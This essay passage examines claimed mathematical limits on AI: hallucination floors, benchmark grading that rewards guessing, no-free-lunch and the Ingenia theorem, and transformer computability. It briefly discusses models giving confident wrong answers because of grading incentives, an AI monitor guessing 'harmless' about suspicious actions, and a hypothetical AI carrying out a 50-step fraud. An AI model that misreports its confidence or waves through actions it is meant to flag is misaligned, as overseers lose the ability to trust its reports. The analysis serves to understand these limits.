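Rewording can make solvable arithmetic unsolvable because "wording" here includes describing a number by a program that prints closer and closer approximations to it. For example, a question the AI gets wrong can describe the two dose rates by programs that contain a copy of the AI. The programs print identical digits while they simulate the AI working on the same question. Once the simulated AI has picked a treatment, they print later digits that make the other treatment faster. The AI has then picked wrongly, although the patient would lose only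 an immeasurably small fraction of a second.

Bastounis and colleagues calculate that a question the AI fails on need not be much longer than the AI's own program, at most 3,300 characters longer if the program is written in MATLAB. A large language model's program includes billions of numbers, so such a question would be far longer than the model could accept as input. They reply that the code for the AI's arithmetic is enough, without those numbers. They also argue that an AI at human level can't have a maximum input length, because a person with a scroll bar can find the last digit of a string of any length. That may be right, but a system that rejects questions for being too long is doing what the paper recommends, which is to say "I don't know".

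Their claim that a human-level AI "cannot be 'almost sure'" also needs careful reading. They rule out a checker that beats a coin flip on *every* input, but a checker could still be right about nearly all the inputs that occur.

### Facts that appear only once

The statistical proofs are about more familiar mistakes, such as getting someone's birthday wrong. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), start from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. With invented numbers, the idea is this:

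1. A model's training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all of them correct. In 20 million of these, the person appears nowhere else in the data.
2. Take out one statement at random. There is a 20% chance that its subject is missing from the rest. The next birthday statement that somebody writes should be much like the one we took out, so there is also about a 20% chance that its subject is missing from the data.
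3. A model that reproduces the statistics of the text will therefore devote about 20% of its birthday statements to people it has no data on.
4. Names don't predict birthdays, so for these people the model can only pick a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. About 20% of its birthday statements are false.

The training data contained no errors, so cleaning it up would not help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

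s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this bound, s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. In the birthday example, s is 0.2, E is 364 and N is 100 million. The two middle terms total about 0.02, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%. The bound could not be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm with an error rate of about 20%.

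Calibration usually means the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. The δ in the formula is a weaker version of this, which compares the total probability a model gives to the answers it rates as likely with the frequency of those answers in the training distribution. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero. If δ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the predictions, and training would already have made that change.

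The floor is a result about base models, which have been through only this stage of training. Chatbots have had further training, which can leave them less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before that training and worse calibration after it. As miscalibration (δ) grows, the floor falls, and in the birthday example it would disappear at δ = 0.2. Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it put too much weight on facts it had learned well.

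Kalai and colleagues give a simpler counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A system that answers questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

The floor also applies only to arbitrary facts, which one has to learn by observation. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala distinguish these from systematic facts, which follow from rules. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original bound also requires the unseen possibilities to greatly outnumber the true statements and the training examples. If they don't, the bound sets no minimum rate of hallucination.

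Mistakes about systematic facts have different causes and remedies. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

People have no advantage over models on the arbitrary facts. Someone who has never heard of you doesn't know your birthday either, but they would usually say so. The statistical theorem doesn't prevent a model from learning to do the same.

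### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for hallucination. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the other 30. One model abstains on those 30 and scores 70. The other guesses and, on average, scores 73 and makes 27 false statements. The guessing model ranks higher on the leaderboard, so a company that trains its models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

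Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. If the instruction is to answer only when more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. This makes the expected score from answering positive exactly when the chance of being right is above t. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, which looks like a slip, since the formula gives 3.) The expected scores for one question are:

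| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

"I don't know" always scores 0, so if wrong answers aren't penalized, answering beats abstaining even with a 10% chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the guesser in the example above would score 73 − 27 = 46 points on average, which is lower than the score of the model that abstained.

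The arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from it. Tests are also not the only pressure towards guessing. Imamura mentions experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. A company could therefore have commercial reasons to sell a model that guesses, even if every benchmark stopped rewarding guesswork.

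One leading benchmark has changed. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models independently, made much the same complaint about grading when it introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A revised version with 3,000 questions now counts toward the firm's overall ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of a model's overall score and avoiding wrong guesses another 5%. If a model gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest, one extra guess would raise its expected score only if the guess was more likely to be right than wrong.

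### How widely guessing rates differ

The same test also measures guessing directly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls this measure the hallucination rate and defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. "Guessing rate" is a better name, because the measure leaves out the questions a model got right.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort share the lowest rate on the current version of the test, 4%. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In October the firm dropped questions that had become too easy, so rates from before and after are not strictly comparable.

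The diagonal theorem of Xu and colleagues applies equally to every computable system, so it can't explain why some of these models guess so much more than others. Something the companies control must account for the difference. OpenAI nearly halved the rate from one model to the next, and Artificial Analysis found that accuracy did not fall as a result.

But a model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model with a high rate can also get most questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly, more than any other model on the test, and has the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, the model is wrong on about 12% of questions and declines or only partly answers about 9%, which puts its guessing rate above half.

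Companies also publish hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The early copies gave a rate of 4.2%, and one saved about three hours after the first gave 2%. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis used different tests, so both could be right, but a hallucination rate means little without a description of the test.

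### Does hallucination make AI more dangerous or less?

Wrong answers do cause harm. Xu and colleagues cite an airline that was held liable after its chatbot gave a passenger bad advice. They also warn that hallucination could be physically dangerous in a robot that relies on a language model to sense and act on its surroundings.

This is an accidental AI risk, since nobody needs to intend the harm. But the theorems don't imply that a mistake like the airline chatbot's is unavoidable. An airline has a finite number of ticket rules, and a chatbot can look them up or refer the passenger to staff.

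The argument that an AI that can't stop making mistakes can't be very dangerous is partly right, because mistakes can ruin a complicated plan, but it is weaker if the AI can repair them. Suppose a fraud takes 50 steps, the AI gets each step wrong 2% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the scheme. The fraud then succeeds about 36% of the time. If the AI can check its work and repair nine mistakes out of ten, the figure rises to about 90%. Many harmful tasks provide ways to check for mistakes. An attacker trying to break into a computer can tell whether an attempt worked, and can often try again if it didn't. The AI systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026 benefited from the same kind of feedback, since a proof checker rejects a false step however confidently it is worded.

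Other harms don't require much accuracy. A swindler who sends ten thousand messages can still succeed if a thousand of them are nonsense, and someone spreading false rumors doesn't need a truthful model. The theorems put no upper limit on how reliable a model can be on the particular steps of a harmful plan, and the argument that hallucination makes models safer depends on such a limit. People also make things up, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate with students in exams, and this hasn't stopped people from causing harm.

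Reducing hallucination therefore has mixed effects on risk. It prevents accidents like the airline's, but it also makes a model more reliable for people who use it to do harm. Abstention probably brings its clearest gain in oversight. Companies already use AI models to check the work of other AI models, and people cannot read all of that work themselves. If a monitor answers "I don't know" about a suspicious action instead of guessing "harmless", a person has a reason to look at it.

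## Does learning theory show that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a program can generalize from examples. Some researchers conclude from its theorems that no realistic amount of data and computing will produce an AI with the general abilities of a person. Their argument starts from the fact that any training set is finite and an AI can meet far more situations than its training data contains. Logic alone doesn't guarantee that the new situations will resemble the old ones. This argument is more ambitious than the one for the statistical limit on hallucination, which comes from facts that the training data barely covers.

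### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved the best-known of these theorems in 1996, and he and William Macready published a version for search problems the next year. A small example contains the whole idea. Suppose a shop was open on day 1, closed on day 2, open on day 3 and closed on day 4, and we want to predict days 5 and 6. One learner follows the pattern and guesses "open, closed". Another expects every pattern to break and guesses "closed, open". There are four ways the two days could turn out:

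| Days 5 and 6 | Correct guesses by the pattern-follower | Correct guesses by the contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| open, open | 1 | 1 |
| open, closed | 2 | 0 |
| closed, open | 0 | 2 |
| closed, closed | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four rows are equally likely, both learners get 50% of the unseen days right on average. So does any other learner, because the shop is open on each of the two days in half of the rows. The same holds for any number of unseen cases, because every world in which a guess about a case is right can be paired with a world that differs only in that case, where the guess is wrong.

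The result depends entirely on giving every row the same weight in the average. That amounts to assuming that the shopkeeper tosses a fair coin each morning, in which case the four days of evidence cannot help anyone predict another day.

The assumption becomes stranger as the number of cases grows. Questions described by ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible inputs, and there are 2^1024 ways to label them all "yes" or "no". Fewer than 2^101 programs are 100 bits or shorter, so fewer than one labeling in 2^923 can be described that briefly. Nearly all the worlds in the average are noise, so the theorem is informative only about a learner whose own world is typical of them.

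### Is our world a typical one?

The AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* to argue against the idea that an AI could improve itself until it far surpassed humans. He reasoned that if no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, general intelligence does not exist. In his view, every intelligence, including ours, is specialized for some set of problems, and an AI has no general ability that it could keep improving.

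Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied later that year that the theorem is about a universe without order, whereas ours has order, and some minds in it do better than others across a huge range of problems. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have been to the Moon, although evolution didn't select either species for building rockets.

Yudkowsky's point about order seems a decisive reply to the theorem. Averaged over all possible worlds, a human predicts no better than a chimpanzee or random guessing, so we can't use that average to judge how far one mind can outdo another in this world. Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. Those arguments don't rely on the theorem, and Yudkowsky's point doesn't refute them.

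If the labels in a dataset were drawn evenly from all possible labelings, almost no program could compress them. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that neural networks compress the labels of real datasets substantially. Even networks designed for images could compress the labels of tabular data unrelated to images. They also found that language models give more probability to simple sequences than to complicated ones, even before training, when their weights are random. The inductive bias of neural networks, meaning their built-in preference for some patterns over others, appears to suit real-world data.

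This removes the no-free-lunch theorem as an obstacle, but it doesn't show that human-level ability can be learned, because a simple pattern can still be very hard to find. For example, the output of a good cipher has a short description, which consists of the cipher and its key, but it looks like noise to anyone without the key.

### General at what?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026) makes a related argument about the word "general". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Majumdar defines it relative to a distribution of tasks and a budget of resources, and shows that no agent with a weakness qualifies under every distribution.

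The proof uses a distribution in which only the agent's worst task ever comes up. If an agent scores 95% on 99 tasks and 0% on the hundredth, its expected score is 0% when only the hundredth task comes up. In general, an agent's lowest expected score across all distributions equals its score on its worst task.

No person is generally intelligent by this standard either. Majumdar accepts this, noting that humans routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic. He also concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive have no formal meaning unless they specify the tasks. That is a reasonable demand, but a forecast that AI will be able to do a software engineer's job by a certain year meets it, as does a warning that AI will be able to break into power grids. The theorem has no bearing on whether either prediction is correct.

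Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make an agent lose its generality, which is more than he proves. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, he has to shift more than 5% of the weight onto a task the agent fails. A smaller shift is enough only if the agent was already close to the limit.

### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, have a more serious argument, which doesn't average over all possible worlds. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program behaves as people do. They also allow that this program might run quickly. What they claim to prove is that finding such a program, or even a poor approximation to it, takes an astronomical amount of time or data.

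Their theorem is named after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning. The problem she faces has these parts:

- A situation, s, is a string of n bits. There is a finite set B of possible behaviors, and in each situation some subset of them, B_s, is human-like.
- Dr. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it.
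- She has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behavior picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat that probability. The margin may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², for example, the program has to beat chance by a hundredth of a percentage point. Dr. Ingenia's probability of success only has to meet the same kind of lenient standard.

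Her data also contains no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the problem is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

The proof uses a puzzle they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies labeled examples and promises that one of two things is true: either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program that short does appreciably better than a coin flip. The puzzle is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard. The rest of the proof goes like this:

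1. Suppose a fast learning method, M, solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take the examples from any instance of the puzzle and give them to M, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviors.
3. Test the program that M returns on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect short program exists, M will very probably have returned something that beats chance by a detectable margin. If none exists, M cannot have done so. The test therefore solves the puzzle.
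5. M would then give us a fast method for an NP-hard problem. Hardly anyone believes that there is one, so there is presumably no such M.

The proof needs a slightly stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, namely that no fast method, even one that uses randomness, can solve NP-hard problems. Few experts would object to that.

van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions. Every existing AI came from a procedure that finished in a feasible time, so none of them can have solved the problem. In their view, existing systems fail to capture human behavior "even approximately", and any AI built within the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", something that looks like a mind without being one. They extend this to single capacities such as language and reasoning. Building a mind piece by piece would not help, they argue, since a fast way to make the pieces and put them together would be a fast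 way to make the whole.

They also argue that people find AI so human-like because they haven't tested it hard enough.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The problem is in step 2, because Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behavior, but the examples in the puzzle can come from nearly anything. Van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean the distribution of human behavior when they introduce the problem, but their proof allows D to be any distribution whose samples a fast process can generate. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that M might work well on data about people and fail on the puzzle, in which case steps 3 to 5 don't follow.

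The proof works if M has to handle every such distribution, but the theorem is then that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program can produce. Learning theorists have accepted this since the 1980s, and it isn't specifically about minds.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument would also apply to tasks that machines can already learn. One is classifying ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs on which neural networks learned to recognize objects in 2012. Nothing in the proof changes if we replace "human behavior" with "ImageNet labels", so if the proof were sound, learning to classify ImageNet would be intractable too. So would learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial.

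Worst-case hardness doesn't imply that a particular case is hard, just as the chess theorem for n × n boards doesn't apply to the ordinary board. Guerzhoy compares this with satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. It is NP-hard in general, but easy when each condition mentions only two of the values. A claim that a particular list is hard therefore has to be based on the conditions in that list.

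The same gap undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's problem is an easier version of the real one. Clean data and a low standard of success make it easier, but having to handle every distribution makes it harder, possibly by much more.

To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behavior contains patterns as hard to learn as the ones in the puzzle. Guerzhoy doubts the natural argument for this, which is that people can follow any set of instructions, so the outputs of arbitrary programs are somewhere in the data. People have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. Data that includes their notes is easier to learn from. Without the notes, some behavior is unpredictable, as when a person encrypts a message with a secret random key, but failing to predict it isn't a flaw in an AI, since another person couldn't predict it either.

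Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI can be learned from data. Human behavior could still be too hard to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

Another problem with applying the theorem to existing systems is that its standard, beating chance, is very low. Van Rooij and colleagues say that real AI systems fail to meet it. For written replies, chance level is the share of all possible strings of characters that a person might plausibly write in answer, which is practically zero. Language models produce plausible replies far more often than this, even to prompts thousands of words long. Careful tests find many differences between models and people, but a system can have many such differences and still beat chance.

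A defender could correctly answer that no test on prompts of a fixed length can show that a system meets the standard, because the margin only has to hold as n grows without limit. But for the same reason, the theorem can't show that systems used on inputs of limited length are decoys.

Guerzhoy's critique has since come out in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues do attach importance to restricting the distributions to those a fast process can generate. If human thought is a fast computation, human behavior meets that condition. But so do countless distributions unrelated to people, including ones full of gibberish, and the proof works only if M can handle those too.

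In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated the theorem as an established result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, without addressing the objection in the main text. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". This goes beyond the 2024 paper, which was about what engineers could do in the next few decades. NP-hardness would not justify "never" even if the proof did apply to human behavior, because it concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem.

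### Networks that exist but cannot be found

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022) that for some problems an accurate and stable network exists, but no algorithm can produce it, however much data and computing power the algorithm has. A network is stable if a tiny change in its input never causes a large change in its output. The result is a limit on computability, like Turing's, so it doesn't depend on any conjecture about running times.

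A network can exist and still be impossible to find because computers handle numbers such as √2 through approximations. An algorithm can request any finite number of digits, but it has to stop at some point. In some problems the right answer jumps when a quantity crosses an exact value, and no finite number of digits is guaranteed to show which side of that value the quantity is on. As Antun put it in a University of Cambridge summary, "you can never get the perfect information to build the required neural network". The medical example of Bastounis and colleagues, in which two treatments deliver a drug at almost identical rates, works the same way. Hansen is an author of both papers.

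The theorem is quite specific about how much accuracy one loses. For any whole number K above 2, there are problems for which:

- No training algorithm can produce a network that is correct to K digits with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but there is no limit on how much data it may need.
- Some algorithm can reach K − 2 digits from a fixed amount of data.

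For problems with K = 10, the limit wouldn't affect an engineer who needs eight correct digits. For problems with K = 3, a fixed amount of data can yield only one correct digit, which could be useless. To judge how serious the limit is for a real task, we would have to know which kind of problem it is. The three mathematicians also identify conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable and accurate network, and according to the Cambridge summary, the result doesn't make all AI unreliable.

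This limit also applies to people, because a mathematician given the same digits as the computer lacks the same information. The theorem was partly a response to a problem about the limits of human and machine intelligence, which Steve Smale posed for the mathematics of the twenty-first century.

If anything, this result is a reason to worry more about accidents. Hansen calls instability a "major liability" where AI diagnoses disease or drives cars, because a change too small for a person to see might alter the output. An AI with this weakness can still do harm, and a guarantee against such failures isn't always possible.

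### People and evolution learn from finite data too

Children learn to talk and to behave acceptably from a few years of examples, so learning human-like behavior from data can't be intractable for every possible method. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn from every distribution. This applies to children as well, since no child could learn to predict the output of a good cipher from examples. Children succeed because their brains are already suited to what they have to learn.

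van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a child already has a human mind and doesn't need to build one. They distinguish carefully between having a mind and making one, and their theorem leaves room for human thought to be fast and efficient. On this view, the hard part was getting a brain with the right biases in the first place, and a child gets that for free.

Evolution produced creatures with human-level language. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues that if no physical process could feasibly do this, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ than to accept such an unlikely event. But it is easier to reject the premise, because a problem can be intractable in general even if the case evolution faced was not.

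Evolution had billions of years and an entire planet, so its success doesn't show that a company can do the same in a decade. It also had no target to match. Whatever our ancestors ended up doing counted as human behavior, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce behavior that is already fixed. Evolution therefore proves that a blind physical process can produce general intelligence, but not that anyone can recover it from records of what people do.

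This difference matters less for AI risk than for cognitive science, because a system can drain bank accounts without doing it the way a human thief would. Van Rooij and colleagues are mainly concerned that psychologists will mistake AI systems for models of the mind, and for that concern it matters whether a system works as people do. They don't argue that decoys are harmless, and they mention various kinds of social damage from current AI.

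Engineers aren't limited to imitation either. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games in its training data, and beat the strongest chess program of the time. The rules of chess determined whether it had won, and it learned from those results. Today's models get similar feedback from proof checkers and software tests. Dr. Ingenia's problem excludes such feedback, because the only information in it comes from samples of human behavior.

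## Do proven limits on transformers limit what AI agents can do?

The theorems of learning theory concern whether training can find a good program. Other theorems limit what a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, can compute with any setting of its weights, so better training data cannot overcome these limits. Some writers conclude that AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, will always fail once a task is complicated enough.

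### One pass through a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from other positions in the text, and a small calculation then updates every list. One run through the whole stack is called a pass, and it produces one new token.

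Engineers choose the number of layers when they design a transformer, so a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, measured how much computation a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, performs on 17-token prompts. The model performed 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or asked for a number whose square equals four times its double minus twelve.

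Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out what this rigidity implies. They compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, for example, and a majority gate does so if more than half of them are. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits of these gates can solve it under two conditions:

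- The depth of the circuit, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays the same however long the input gets.
- The number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a circuit of this kind can always reproduce one pass of a transformer. They also require that one program, using very little memory, can generate the circuits for all input lengths. The proof assumes that the number of digits in each of the transformer's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Real models use a fixed number of digits, which is a stricter limit.

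Such circuits can do many operations in parallel but very few in sequence. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and we want to know where it ends up after a long list of instructions for rearranging the cups. Following the list takes one step per instruction. With enough helpers, we could instead merge neighboring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for a thousand instructions and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists believe that the cup problem lies outside TC0.

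In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues tested transformers on a task of this type. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing among five possibilities.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theorem applies only to large enough inputs, and a transformer may solve the same problem easily when the input is small. Many current models have enough layers to do twenty rounds of merging, if training happened to find that method. The theorem's consequences also rest on a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that it is still open whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If the two were equal, the cups problem would be in TC0.

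People do no better when they have to answer at a glance. Hardly anyone could look at a page of instructions for swapping cups and immediately see where the ball ends up. We would follow the list with a finger or make notes.

### Writing out the steps

Language models can make notes too, because each token they write becomes part of the text that the next pass can use. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledged in 2022 that their theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, which a chatbot does whenever it writes more than one token. With a chain of thought, a model can write down where the ball is after each instruction, so each pass only has to apply one instruction to the last recorded position.

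A year later, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. The answer depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Hardly more; Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where this helps |
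| About n | Track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups, but solve nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| About n² | Also decide whether one can drive from A to B on a map of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

To prove the last row, one shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each step the machine takes. The text can't be erased, so the model never has a current copy of the tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how it manages:

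1. Each written token records what the machine did at that step, including which way its head moved.
2. By adding up all the moves so far, the model works out where the head is now.
3. Attention finds the last time the head was at that position.
4. The symbol written at that time is the one now on the tape, so the model can look up the machine's next move.

Each pass does a small, bounded amount of work, but the sequence of passes can carry out any polynomial-time computation, just as an ordinary processor runs complex programs through instructions that each do very little.

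Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified network. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that standard attention is enough to simulate any Turing machine, if the model's output can be arbitrarily long. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes would often be impractical.

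### Memory and tools

Real models can read only a limited amount of text at once. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a model with this limit that always gives the same output for the same input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Strictly speaking, so is a laptop with a disk of fixed size. He showed that an existing Google model could run any program, with no change to its weights, once he connected it to an external memory that it could read and write.

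Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) then did without the separate memory in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They used a simple universal computer, one that can run any program. It has 1,857 rules, and at each step it reads two symbols from the front of a string, looks up a rule, and adds one or two symbols to the end. An automated search found a prompt with which Meta's Llama 4 applied every rule correctly. Each step depends only on the prompt and the two symbols in view, and the model was set to answer the same way every time, so checking every rule was enough to cover computations of any length.

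This result rules out one kind of impossibility, but it is poor evidence of competence. Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from networks with random weights and no language training, after training a translator between the computer's symbols and the network's inputs and outputs. Those networks could in principle run any program, but they lack the skills for a task such as booking a flight.

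Tools make a bigger practical difference. An agent that can run code can write a short loop that traces a million cup instructions on an ordinary processor, so it doesn't have to trace them token by token. The theorem about a single pass doesn't apply to that processor.

### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka claim that agents remain limited anyway. Their argument goes like this:

1. For a prompt of N tokens, attention takes about N² · d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token.
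2. Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem, the same one that makes generalized chess intractable, implies that some tasks need more time than this.
3. So if a prompt contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N, that takes n³ steps or more, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

The paper counts even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model didn't carry out the computation properly. Its examples of tasks that are too hard include listing every string of k tokens, multiplying large matrices, and checking that a salesman's route through 20 cities is the shortest.

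The bound in step 1 applies to producing one token, according to the paper's own description of how a model generates text. A model that writes a thousand tokens makes a thousand passes, and the theorem doesn't limit the number of passes. Hartmanis and Stearns compared machines whose running time is a fixed function of the input length. A model that may keep writing for as long as the task requires has no such fixed running time, so step 3 doesn't follow. The argument also conflicts with the last row of Merrill and Sabharwal's table, because many problems in P take n³ steps or more.

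The bound is high even for one pass. A cubic task on 16 items takes about 4,000 steps, while the small Llama model used 109 billion operations on its 17-token prompts. Because n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N² · d only if n is larger than d, and d is usually in the thousands.

Sikka and Sikka consider reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and say that "intuitively" they don't believe these escape the limit. Their first reason is that each step is still only as complex as before, which is true but does not limit the total computation across steps. Their second is that the number of tokens a model may spend on reasoning is far too small for many complex tasks. This is a reasonable point about compute budgets, but it is not a theorem, and companies can raise the token limit.

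Sikka and Sikka use the salesman example to argue that agents can't check one another's work. They say a checker that uses no heuristics or approximations has to compare the route with all the others, about 6 × 10^16 of them for 20 cities. But an exact method known since 1962 needs only about n² · 2^n steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about 400 million, which a laptop can do in seconds, and an agent could write the program. For much larger n, an exact check would be as hopeless for a human dispatcher as for an agent. If the argument did work, AI systems also couldn't monitor other AI systems, so it would be no cause for relief.

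The paper's claim became broader in press coverage. After the magazine Wired featured the paper, Landymore covered it for the website Futurism under the headline *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, which left out the qualification "beyond a certain complexity". Landymore quotes Vishal Sikka's remark to Wired about agents: "There is no way they can be reliable." But in the same interview Sikka said that the limitation applies to "a pure LLM" and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The paper also acknowledges that several models together can do more than one model can. Since an agent is a language model with components around it, these concessions leave very little support for the claim about agents.

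### Do errors pile up?

A different argument, associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is that a model can take many steps but will make a mistake in one of them. If each step is correct with probability p, a task of n steps is completed without error with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

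The formula assumes that errors are independent. If a model instead gets every step right on 99 tasks out of 100 and every step wrong on the other, it is still right on 99% of steps but completes 99% of the tasks. Real models probably fall somewhere between these two cases. The formula also assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, although many tasks can be completed in more than one way.

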